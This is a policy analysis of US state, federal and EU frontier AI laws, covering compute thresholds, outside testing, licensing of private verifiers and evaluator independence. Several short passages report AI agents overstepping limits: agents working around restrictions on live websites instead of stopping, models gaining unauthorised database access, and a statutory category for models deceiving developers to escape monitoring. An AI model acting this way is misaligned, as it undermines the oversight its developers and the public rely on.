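Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own, but only if the federal law requires equivalent or stricter outside audits. A federal disclosure law modelled on SB 53 would not qualify. Congress could still override the states, and a December 2025 presidential order already directs agencies to challenge state AI laws (DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)).

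| Law | Developers bound | Outside assessment | Timing | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Models presumed covered above 10^25 operations | Independent evaluators for Code signatories, with two exemptions | Before release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | None required; developer discloses any it used | Disclosure by release | $1 million per violation |
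| New York RAISE Act | Closely follows California | None required; disclosure as in California | Disclosure by release | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois act | Same as California | Audit of compliance from 2028 | Yearly, whatever the release date | $1 million, then $3 million |

MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared state approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". The gap between the European and American thresholds is harder to close. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that governments agree on the broad outline of frontier AI rules but differ over definitions and scope, and that such details have often held up legislation.

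### One model under four laws

Suppose a company with revenue of $20 billion finishes a model on 1 March 2028 and plans to sell it in Europe and the United States from 1 April. Training took 3 × 10^26 operations, so all four laws apply. The company's own tests find that the model can break into well-defended corporate networks.

In Europe, the Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so the Commission already knows about this one. The company has signed the Code, and the model is better at hacking than any earlier one, so outside evaluators must test it for cyberattack risk. If they start on 1 March and take 20 business days, they finish at the end of the month. If they conclude that users can easily get around the model's safeguards, the company has to take that finding into account, but its own managers decide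 whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the managers accept it, sales begin on 1 April, and the full report may reach the AI Office about three weeks later.

The Commission could then investigate and ask the company to withdraw the model, and could fine it $600 million if it refused. None of the American laws gives a regulator comparable power. But customers would probably already have the model by then, and withdrawal would achieve little if the company had published the weights.

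California might learn of the hacking ability before launch. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months, and the March summary could mention the ability. SB 53 gives the office no power to delay the launch. On 1 April the company publishes its own account of the tests. The attorney general can sue if the account is misleading or if the company broke its framework, but the act provides only for fines. New York would receive much the same information and could impose larger fines for repeat violations.

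Illinois and New York both require large developers to file a disclosure statement. From 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. It contains nothing about the model's safety, and the act doesn't let the state reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file pays $1,000 a day. The company in the example has filed, so it can launch on 1 April. If the auditor finds in October that the company skipped a hacking test it had promised in its framework, the public could read a redacted account in November.

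The evaluators' warning in late March therefore stops the launch only if the company's managers choose to act on it. China's filing system for public AI services comes closer to an approval requirement. Developers sometimes hold models back from places with stricter rules. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the AI policy research centre GovAI, notes that companies have released some models late in both places or not at all. But Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act can't be the only reason.

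### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks submitted under it are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will begin annual reporting on incidents on 1 January 2027, with the companies' names removed. Until then, outsiders can judge the law mainly by the frameworks and launch reports that companies publish.

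Anthropic's documents show a weakness in that arrangement. The company wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that can go further. The state can enforce the framework. Readers might reasonably take the policy as a commitment too, but promises that appear only there are much harder to enforce.

Companies can also weaken their frameworks. Model Republic's 2026 commentary *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* revives a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training wouldn't accept limits on returns. SB 53 requires a company that changes its framework to publish the new version and explain the change. This gives critics information they can use, but the weaker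 version stays in force.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (November 2026), gives the most detailed defence of the California approach. It argues that SB 53 eases the dilemma of regulating too early or too late by producing evidence, since companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and government bodies check their claims. Several contributors to the report have since taken jobs at organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

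So far, checking is the weaker half of SB 53. The law gives no agency the power to inspect a company or test its model, so officials mostly compare documents with one another and with what whistleblowers tell them. A year after the law passed, Ziosi and colleagues still treat basic questions as open, such as which companies it should cover and how detailed a framework has to be. They also conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, and in 2026 the state passed laws to set standards for private verifiers and register AI auditors (Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

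They also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The statute defines these incidents narrowly. A "critical safety incident" generally involves a death or injury, or a catastrophe that seriously harms more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's records, injured nobody and did $20 million of damage, its developer would usually have no duty under SB 53 to report it.

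## Which models and which moment the law would catch

California, New York and Illinois apply their frontier laws only to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Governor Newsom warned in 2024 that a compute threshold could miss smaller models that are just as dangerous, and by the end of 2026 this one excluded some of the most capable models on the market. Legislators can also define coverage by the size of the company or the measured abilities of the model. Developers need to know in advance whether a rule will apply to them, and the rule has to be hard to avoid and still make sense a few years later. Compute, company size and capability each fail to meet at least one of these requirements well.

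### Training compute

A developer can calculate its training compute before it starts. In a hypothetical example, 20,000 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second would reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days. The company therefore knows months ahead whether the law will apply and has time to book evaluators. Outsiders have to guess, because developers keep these figures from their competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates for Anthropic's models have usually been too high. A regulator would need the company's own records to check whether a model was over the threshold.

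Whether the law covers a model also depends on which operations count. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards its better attempts at practice tasks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count the operations used in both stages and in any later substantial modification. A developer that spent 8 × 10^25 operations on the first stage and 3 × 10^25 on the second would therefore have a frontier model.

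The bill doesn't clearly count computation used to train a different model. A developer could train a very large model, keep it in-house, and then train a smaller one on its answers, which is called distillation. The smaller model could pick up much of the larger one's ability, but on a plain reading only its own training would count. The bill's emergency orders would extend to models trained on a restricted model's outputs, so the drafters knew about distillation and could have put similar wording in the definition of a frontier model.

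### How a compute threshold ages

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic improvements cut the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations now will need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and about 2.8 × 10^24 in two. If 10^26 is the right threshold today, an equally dangerous model could fall far below it by the end of 2028. The European threshold is ten times lower, but at this rate a model that needs 10^26 operations today would fall below that too after about 15 months.

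The sixfold figure may exaggerate how quickly small training runs catch up. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, a technique makes a run of 10^25 operations four times more efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, though, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, well under the American threshold.

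Kaplan's figures show that the American threshold is already missing capable models. He wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. A few of the largest may have used more. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that these totals include reinforcement learning. The post calls the low totals bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If even one of Anthropic's models exceeded the threshold, American laws would still cover the company, but the duty to publish a report at launch applies only to models above the threshold.

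Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold on its own misses some capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes its training is more efficient. The lower threshold would apply only to large developers, which weakens critics' suspicion that leading companies want rules to shut out start-ups.

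The FRONTIER Act would make it hard to follow this advice. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would review the thresholds at least every two years and take gains in efficiency into account, but could only raise them. Allowing only increases makes sense if companies keep training larger models and Congress wants to regulate only the largest. But Kaplan attributes most recent progress to better algorithms, which would be a reason to lower the thresholds, and only Congress could do that.

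### Company size and the FRONTIER Act's tiers

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The bill defines its tiers using a compute threshold and two tests of company size, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

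| Tier | Who falls in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Risk report by the release of each new or substantially modified model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months | Published safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
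| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, with a report at least every six months |

Size is the easiest trigger to predict, because a company checks its accounts for the previous 36 months on the first day of each month. It is also fairly hard to avoid. The bill counts development spending however the accountants record it, and it includes affiliates' revenue and spending, so a company couldn't avoid the trigger by moving its research into a subsidiary.

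Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the sponsors, said that tying coverage to large research investments would spare smaller innovators, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The revenue tests serve that aim poorly. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on AI and earned $4 billion over three years would need a yearly audit but no continuing assessment, while one that had spent the same amount and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. Spending alone would be a better test, because a company that can spend $10 billion on AI can afford an evaluator whether or not it has customers.

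Any size test measures spending, not danger. As training becomes more efficient, smaller companies will be able to build models that only the largest can build today.

### Measured capability

President Trump's June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, calls for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which systems are "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the director of the National Security Agency makes the decision.

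This trigger is the hardest for a developer to predict, because the developer can't run a classified test itself. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. That helps, but the government can only answer once there is enough of a model to measure, and by then the company may already have spent most of the money. Secrecy does make the test harder to cheat, since a developer can't tune a model to score just under a threshold it doesn't know. The bigger gap is in what the test covers, since a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

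A capability trigger stays relevant as training gets cheaper, but it catches more models every year. If a certain hacking ability takes 36 times less computation to reach in two years, dozens of small companies and universities may be able to reach it. If the ability is still as dangerous, the law should cover them all. But software companies will have used similar models to find and fix their own flaws, so the same ability may do less damage by then. Officials would have to keep revising the threshold and the tests. METR's study *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

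Some of the most important measurements also depend on a company's confidential information. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR sent researchers into Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. A law that depended on such a finding would be hard to defend in court.

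In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a simpler measure called pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would commit not to pass common limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that the measure doesn't capture anything a model learns through reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could cause its own safety problems.

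Combining the triggers works better than choosing one. Officials could use a low compute threshold, such as 10^25 operations, to decide which models to look at. A short set of automated tests could then identify the worrying ones, and only those would need full outside testing. Size would then determine how much paperwork a company must file. The European rules go part of the way, since CSIS notes that the Commission can also designate models below its compute threshold.

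### New versions, open weights and foreign models

Developers update their models constantly, so a law also has to say when a changed model counts as a new one. Requiring a 30-day test for every update would overwhelm evaluators, but exempting all updates would let a developer test a weak model and then improve it without further testing. The FRONTIER Act would require a new report after a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how the developer deploys the model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The under secretary would write detailed criteria within 180 days.

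That definition fits a new feature better than it fits retraining, which can make a model much more capable while its deployment stays the same. It could also miss gradual change. If a developer made ten updates, each too small to count, the tenth version might be very different from the one evaluators assessed. The criteria could prevent this by comparing each version with the last fully assessed one.

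The bill lists publishing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification. A company that had sold access to a model for a year would have to report on it again if publishing the weights called for a new risk assessment. That is sensible because publication can't be undone, but the company can release the report on the same day as the weights, when it is too late to act on it.

Once a developer publishes a model, other people can remove its safeguards with a small amount of extra training. It isn't clear whether the bill would make a two-person company that did this a frontier developer. If the original training compute counts towards the company's total, it owes a report on catastrophic risk that it probably can't produce. If it doesn't count, nobody is responsible for the modified version. The original developer is in the best position to do the testing, so a test before publication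 should assume that someone will remove the safeguards.

Foreign models are harder to regulate. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that operate in interstate or foreign commerce, which would include a Chinese company selling to Americans, but American officials would struggle to inspect that company or collect a fine. The company's model weights may also be available from websites in other countries. An American firm that hosts the model isn't its developer and would have no duties under the bill. CSIS points out that SB 1047 would also have put obligations on companies that supply computing power, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers.

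Chinese developers could also match American models without reaching the American threshold. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them about six or seven months behind. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take about 4 × 10^25 after that delay. A Chinese model trained with that much computation would be above Europe's threshold for systemic risk but below the American one.

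### Whether release is the right moment

Several of the worst-behaved AI agents of 2026 caused damage before or outside any release. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). That month, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

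A test just before release would have come too late to prevent incidents like these, and in some of them the testing itself was dangerous. A law that requires more testing should also require developers and evaluators to contain a model before they test it.

Companies may also decide not to release their strongest models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that many no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Staff would still use it to write code and do research, and someone could still steal it. If a testing law applied only at release, a company worried about its model could avoid the test by keeping the model internal.

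The FRONTIER Act partly covers internal use. Large developers would send the under secretary summaries of internal-use risks, normally every three months, and the verifier of a very large developer would examine internal use as well as release. But if the verifier filed a report on 1 March and the company began using a new model in-house on 2 March, the next scheduled report might not arrive until September. The verifier would have to report sooner if it learned that the new model undermined its earlier conclusions. A laboratory that never sold anything would escape nearly all of these requirements, because without revenue it would stay in the bottom tier.

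In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model, when it starts using one internally, and when it releases one, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, during which staff can still do security and safety research with models that have passed its internal safety checks. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic has also temporarily narrowed the tasks that one experimental model may do.

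The start of internal use is harder to define than a release, because staff can work with unfinished versions of a model during training. A practical rule could apply from the first time a model can act on systems outside its test environment or work on its successor. Internal use is also less visible than a public release, so officials would need people inside the company to check when it begins. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees would help with these checks.

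An earlier trigger would also use up more of the United States' lead. ChinaTalk argues that delaying public release would probably preserve the real gap with China, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from and copy. Restrictions on how companies build models, including limits on using AI for AI research, would use up part of the lead, though probably not all of it. A 90-day wait before a model helps build its successor is one of these restrictions, since it would slow work inside the company, which a delay to public release would not do.

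## Who could run the tests

Every check that a law adds, whether at the start of internal use or at release, needs people who can carry it out. Most of these people now work in government laboratories, small non-profits and security companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let some of them work inside their offices. None of these groups was set up to test every frontier model on a deadline.

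### Government testers

The American government's civilian testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In late 2024 it worked with its British counterpart to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, looking at their abilities in biology, hacking and software development. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 19 benchmarks. It didn't need the company's help, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million in 2024.

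Britain's AI Security Institute advertised £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff on its recruitment pages in 2025. By the end of that year, it said it had tested more than 30 models since its founding in November 2023. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on developers' cooperation.

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign intelligence and helps protect government networks, and it keeps its budget and staff numbers secret. For the reviews that the American AI Security Act would require, developers would also have to give the agency information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk reports that the agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Hacking is close to the NSA's ordinary work, but the agency would probably have to borrow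 biology specialists from elsewhere in government. Foreign developers might hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

### Private testers, inside and outside the companies

Non-profit evaluators tend to specialise. METR measures how well models work without human help and assessed AI's effect on Anthropic's research in October 2026. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, built a test of practical virology problems with help from dozens of virologists. These groups know a great deal about a few dangers, so a law covering several dangers would need several of them.

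Commercial testers can raise money from investors and grow faster. Irregular, a security company that has tested models' hacking abilities for OpenAI and Anthropic, raised $80 million in 2025, according to TechCrunch. Accounting firms may enter the market too. One of California's new laws would exempt licensed accountants from some of its rules for AI auditors, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An accountant can check whether a company followed its own safety procedures but would need to hire specialists to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

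Embedded evaluators could come from any of these organisations. Anthropic's plan, announced in September 2026, would give them desks in its offices, access badges and company laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Altman quickly made a similar commitment for OpenAI. An evaluator who is there every day can watch a model change during training and learn about internal use when it begins, while a visiting team sees only the version it receives. Embedding requires more evaluators, though, since someone with a desk at Anthropic can't easily test a Google model in the same month.

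Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators suggested in a letter that each developer give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety employees. Several groups would be more likely to notice each other's mistakes, but they would also take up more of a scarce workforce.

### Regulatory markets

The proposal to license private verifiers grew out of an idea that Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield published in 2019 and developed in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). They argue that governments lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into detailed technical rules, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable. Under their proposal, the government would decide what outcomes it wants, license private regulators that can achieve them, and require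 AI companies to buy services from one of them. The regulators would compete to find better methods.

Competition among regulators is useful only if government can tell good ones from bad ones. Otherwise regulators can win customers most easily by being cheap and undemanding. Licensing is supposed to prevent this, because a regulator that approved dangerous models would lose its licence.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

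The FRONTIER Act, before the U.S. House of Representatives, follows much of this design but gives private bodies less power. Its independent verification organisations could recommend changes to a developer but couldn't impose them. Only developers in the bill's top tier would have to hire one.

The under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. An organisation would then apply with a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, how it would prescribe corrections and check them, and how it would keep up as the technology changes. It would also have to name any subcontractors and give its staff's qualifications. The under secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Expert panels on particular dangers could advise on these decisions.

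A licensed verifier would judge whether the developer's safety framework, management, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. It uses the same scale for catastrophes as SB 53.

This is a very hard judgement. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $40 billion of benefits and thinks the worst realistic disaster would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of that disaster is 1%, an expected loss of $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 5%, an expected loss of $50 billion. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree by that much. The bill also doesn't require a verifier to test each new model, so one might run its own experiments while another relied mostly on the developer's records.

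The verifier would send each regular report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would carry out the recommended corrections, and the verifier would then have seven more to give an opinion on whether the plan was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check a verifier's findings after a serious incident.

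Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that impaired its work, if it lost its independence, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. It would also lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be adequately protected, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer had failed to act.

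The threat of revocation matters a great deal because the bill would remove most other penalties. It sets fines for developers but none for verifiers, and victims of a catastrophe generally couldn't sue a licensed verifier unless they could prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed and promoted this verification model, says verifiers will be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but under the bill that accountability would come mostly from the risk of losing their licence.

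But catastrophes are rare, so the government could learn little from outcomes about which verifiers are good. Suppose a careful verifier's clients each have a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a careless verifier's clients have a 2% chance. After five years with five clients each, the careful verifier would have a 78% chance of a clean record and the careless one a 60% chance. Officials would therefore have to judge the quality of the verifiers' work, using reports of smaller incidents and repeating some of the tests. They would need their own expert staff to do this, and regulatory markets are supposed to get around the government's shortage of such staff.

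The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity and their independence. Fathom's main criticism is that government needs more ways to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

### California's two laws and the November recommendations

California has gone further than Congress in setting rules for testers. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, on standards for verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors.

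SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for recognising verification organisations and the procedures for suspending them. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the agency to consider an applicant's technical staff, risk assessment methods and independence. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on standards. The law doesn't require any developer to hire a recognised organisation, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

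Developers have one reason to use California's framework for verifying independent AI auditors. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the court can treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* concludes that an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability.

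AB 1405's requirements apply only to auditors. From 1 January 2029, they must register before selling or carrying out a "covered" AI audit in California. They will also have to describe their services and procedures, keep their reports for at least ten years and meet standards of independence, and the public will be able to report misconduct. A covered audit checks the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so a laboratory that only measures whether a model can hack into a bank probably wouldn't need to register. Since SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to have audits, the registry will at first bring little new business to registered auditors.

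The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) records the agency's estimate that even a registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, based on an earlier version of the programme. Congress allowed the whole US AI Safety Institute at most $10 million in 2024.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq. The order refers to people apparently trying to make biological weapons with AI and to AI agents defeating companies' security. It also convened four experts to recommend stronger rules: Hadfield, the former White House officials Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman, and the Stanford professor Rob Reich. One proposal before them was to make frontier companies host a recognised verifier on site, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs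 Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

The Government Operations Agency published the resulting recommendations on 18 November, ten weeks after Newsom signed the voluntary framework. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the recommendations would make outside testing compulsory throughout training, development and deployment, against baseline standards that the state would set. The state would license verifiers and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the group also wants the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that companies don't choose their own. A surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

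The legislature would have to pass these recommendations into law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the report's treatment of independent evaluation. Congress could still stop the plan by passing the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning outside audits and verification. That would probably rule out California's compulsory testing, but AB 1405 might survive because its duties fall on auditors.

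Compulsory testing could also change how companies treat testers. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. The center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which he wrote with his colleague Miranda Bogen and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, says outside assessment could still reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise than internal review.

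### Government laboratories or a licensed market

Gottheimer, who wrote the NSA review bill with Lawler, says outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The lack of clearances is a serious obstacle for some tests, such as whether a model gives correct advice on building a nuclear weapon, because the tester has to know the correct answer and much of that knowledge is classified. It is less of an obstacle for hacking tests, because a tester can build a practice network and see whether the model breaks in. Government can also clear private staff, as it already does for defence contractors, though this takes time.

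His point about capacity also applies to government. His bill lets a developer go ahead if the NSA misses its deadline, so the agency would let models through by default if it had too few reviewers.

Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, supports a licensed market. He argues that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with" and that fixed rules will fail, while competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. But a government laboratory can also change its tests without a new law, and Britain has hired a fair number of technical staff for its institute. A market has a clearer advantage in breadth, because specialists in many fields can sell their services without becoming civil servants.

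In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues draw on nine auditing regimes in other industries to propose how public bodies and private firms could divide the work. The division depends on how dangerous the technology is, how sensitive the information is, and how hard it is to verify a company's claims. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight could review management and security, and run tests that involve only questioning a model and studying its answers.

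For a new model, a government laboratory might test whether it could help with nuclear and biological weapons, while private firms check whether the company protects its weights and follows its safety framework. A private firm could also run routine hacking tests, and the NSA could take over if the model did unusually well. This arrangement uses staff with security clearances where they are needed and spares government staff work that accountants and security consultants already know how to do.

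### How many testers a law would need

The number of testers needed depends on the number of models, the size of each test and the time each tester has. Suppose eight developers each release five covered models a year. Each model needs tests for the four risks in Europe's Code of Practice, and each risk takes four people the Code's usual 20 business days, or four weeks. One model then takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 person-weeks, and 40 models take 2,560. If each tester works 44 weeks a year and spends half of them building new tests, 22 weeks are left for testing, so the work needs about 116 testers.

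The result changes a great deal with what the law requires.

| Requirement | Weeks of work a year | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 models, four risks each | 2,560 | 116 |
| 40 models, but only two risks each need outside tests | 1,280 | 58 |
| 40 models, three separate groups test each one | 7,680 | 349 |
| A lower threshold brings in 100 models | 6,400 | 291 |
| 200 models and updates, all needing full tests | 12,800 | 582 |

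Britain's record gives a rough check on these invented figures. Its institute, which has over 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 models in two years, or about 15 a year. At that rate, testing 40 models a year would take about 270 people. That may be too high, because the institute also does research and doesn't test every model equally thoroughly. Stein and colleagues estimate from other industries that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU could need hundreds of employees.

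Nobody publishes a count of qualified testers. The letter on evaluator standards had more than 200 signatories, but some don't test models, and many testers presumably didn't sign. If there are a few hundred testers worldwide, they could test about 40 models a year only by giving up much of their other work. They couldn't fully test every update, and far fewer would have the security clearances for weapons-related tests. Developers also hire from the same small group, often at higher pay.

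The average understates the staff needed in busy months. If six developers finished models in the same month, full tests would occupy 96 people at once. Testers would then have to cut their work short if the law set a fixed deadline, and some models would have to wait if it didn't. Regulators could shorten the queue by requiring developers to book tests months ahead.

The FRONTIER Act accounts for the shortage by delaying its hiring requirement until a verifier is available. The largest developers would have at least a year to hire a verifier after the under secretary first licensed one with room for a client. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late December. If the first licence followed six months later, developers would have until the middle of 2029 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until the end of that year. If no organisation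 qualified for a licence, the requirement would never take effect.

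## Keeping the testers independent

AI evaluators have scarce skills, but they have mostly had to accept the terms developers offer, because they need a model before its release and only the developer can provide it. The companies "have all the bargaining power", says Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and got only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

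### How testers come to depend on developers

An evaluator who hopes to test a company's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind both of the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to watching what they say because they hope developers will invite them again. Even if the developer never asks for a favourable report, an evaluator can pick the milder of two accurate descriptions, or drop a test that would start an argument, and still regard the report as honest.

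Money can have the same effect. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* about assessors who rely on repeat contracts from one company, own shares in it or later take jobs there. They point to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a deal with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR reports that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest.

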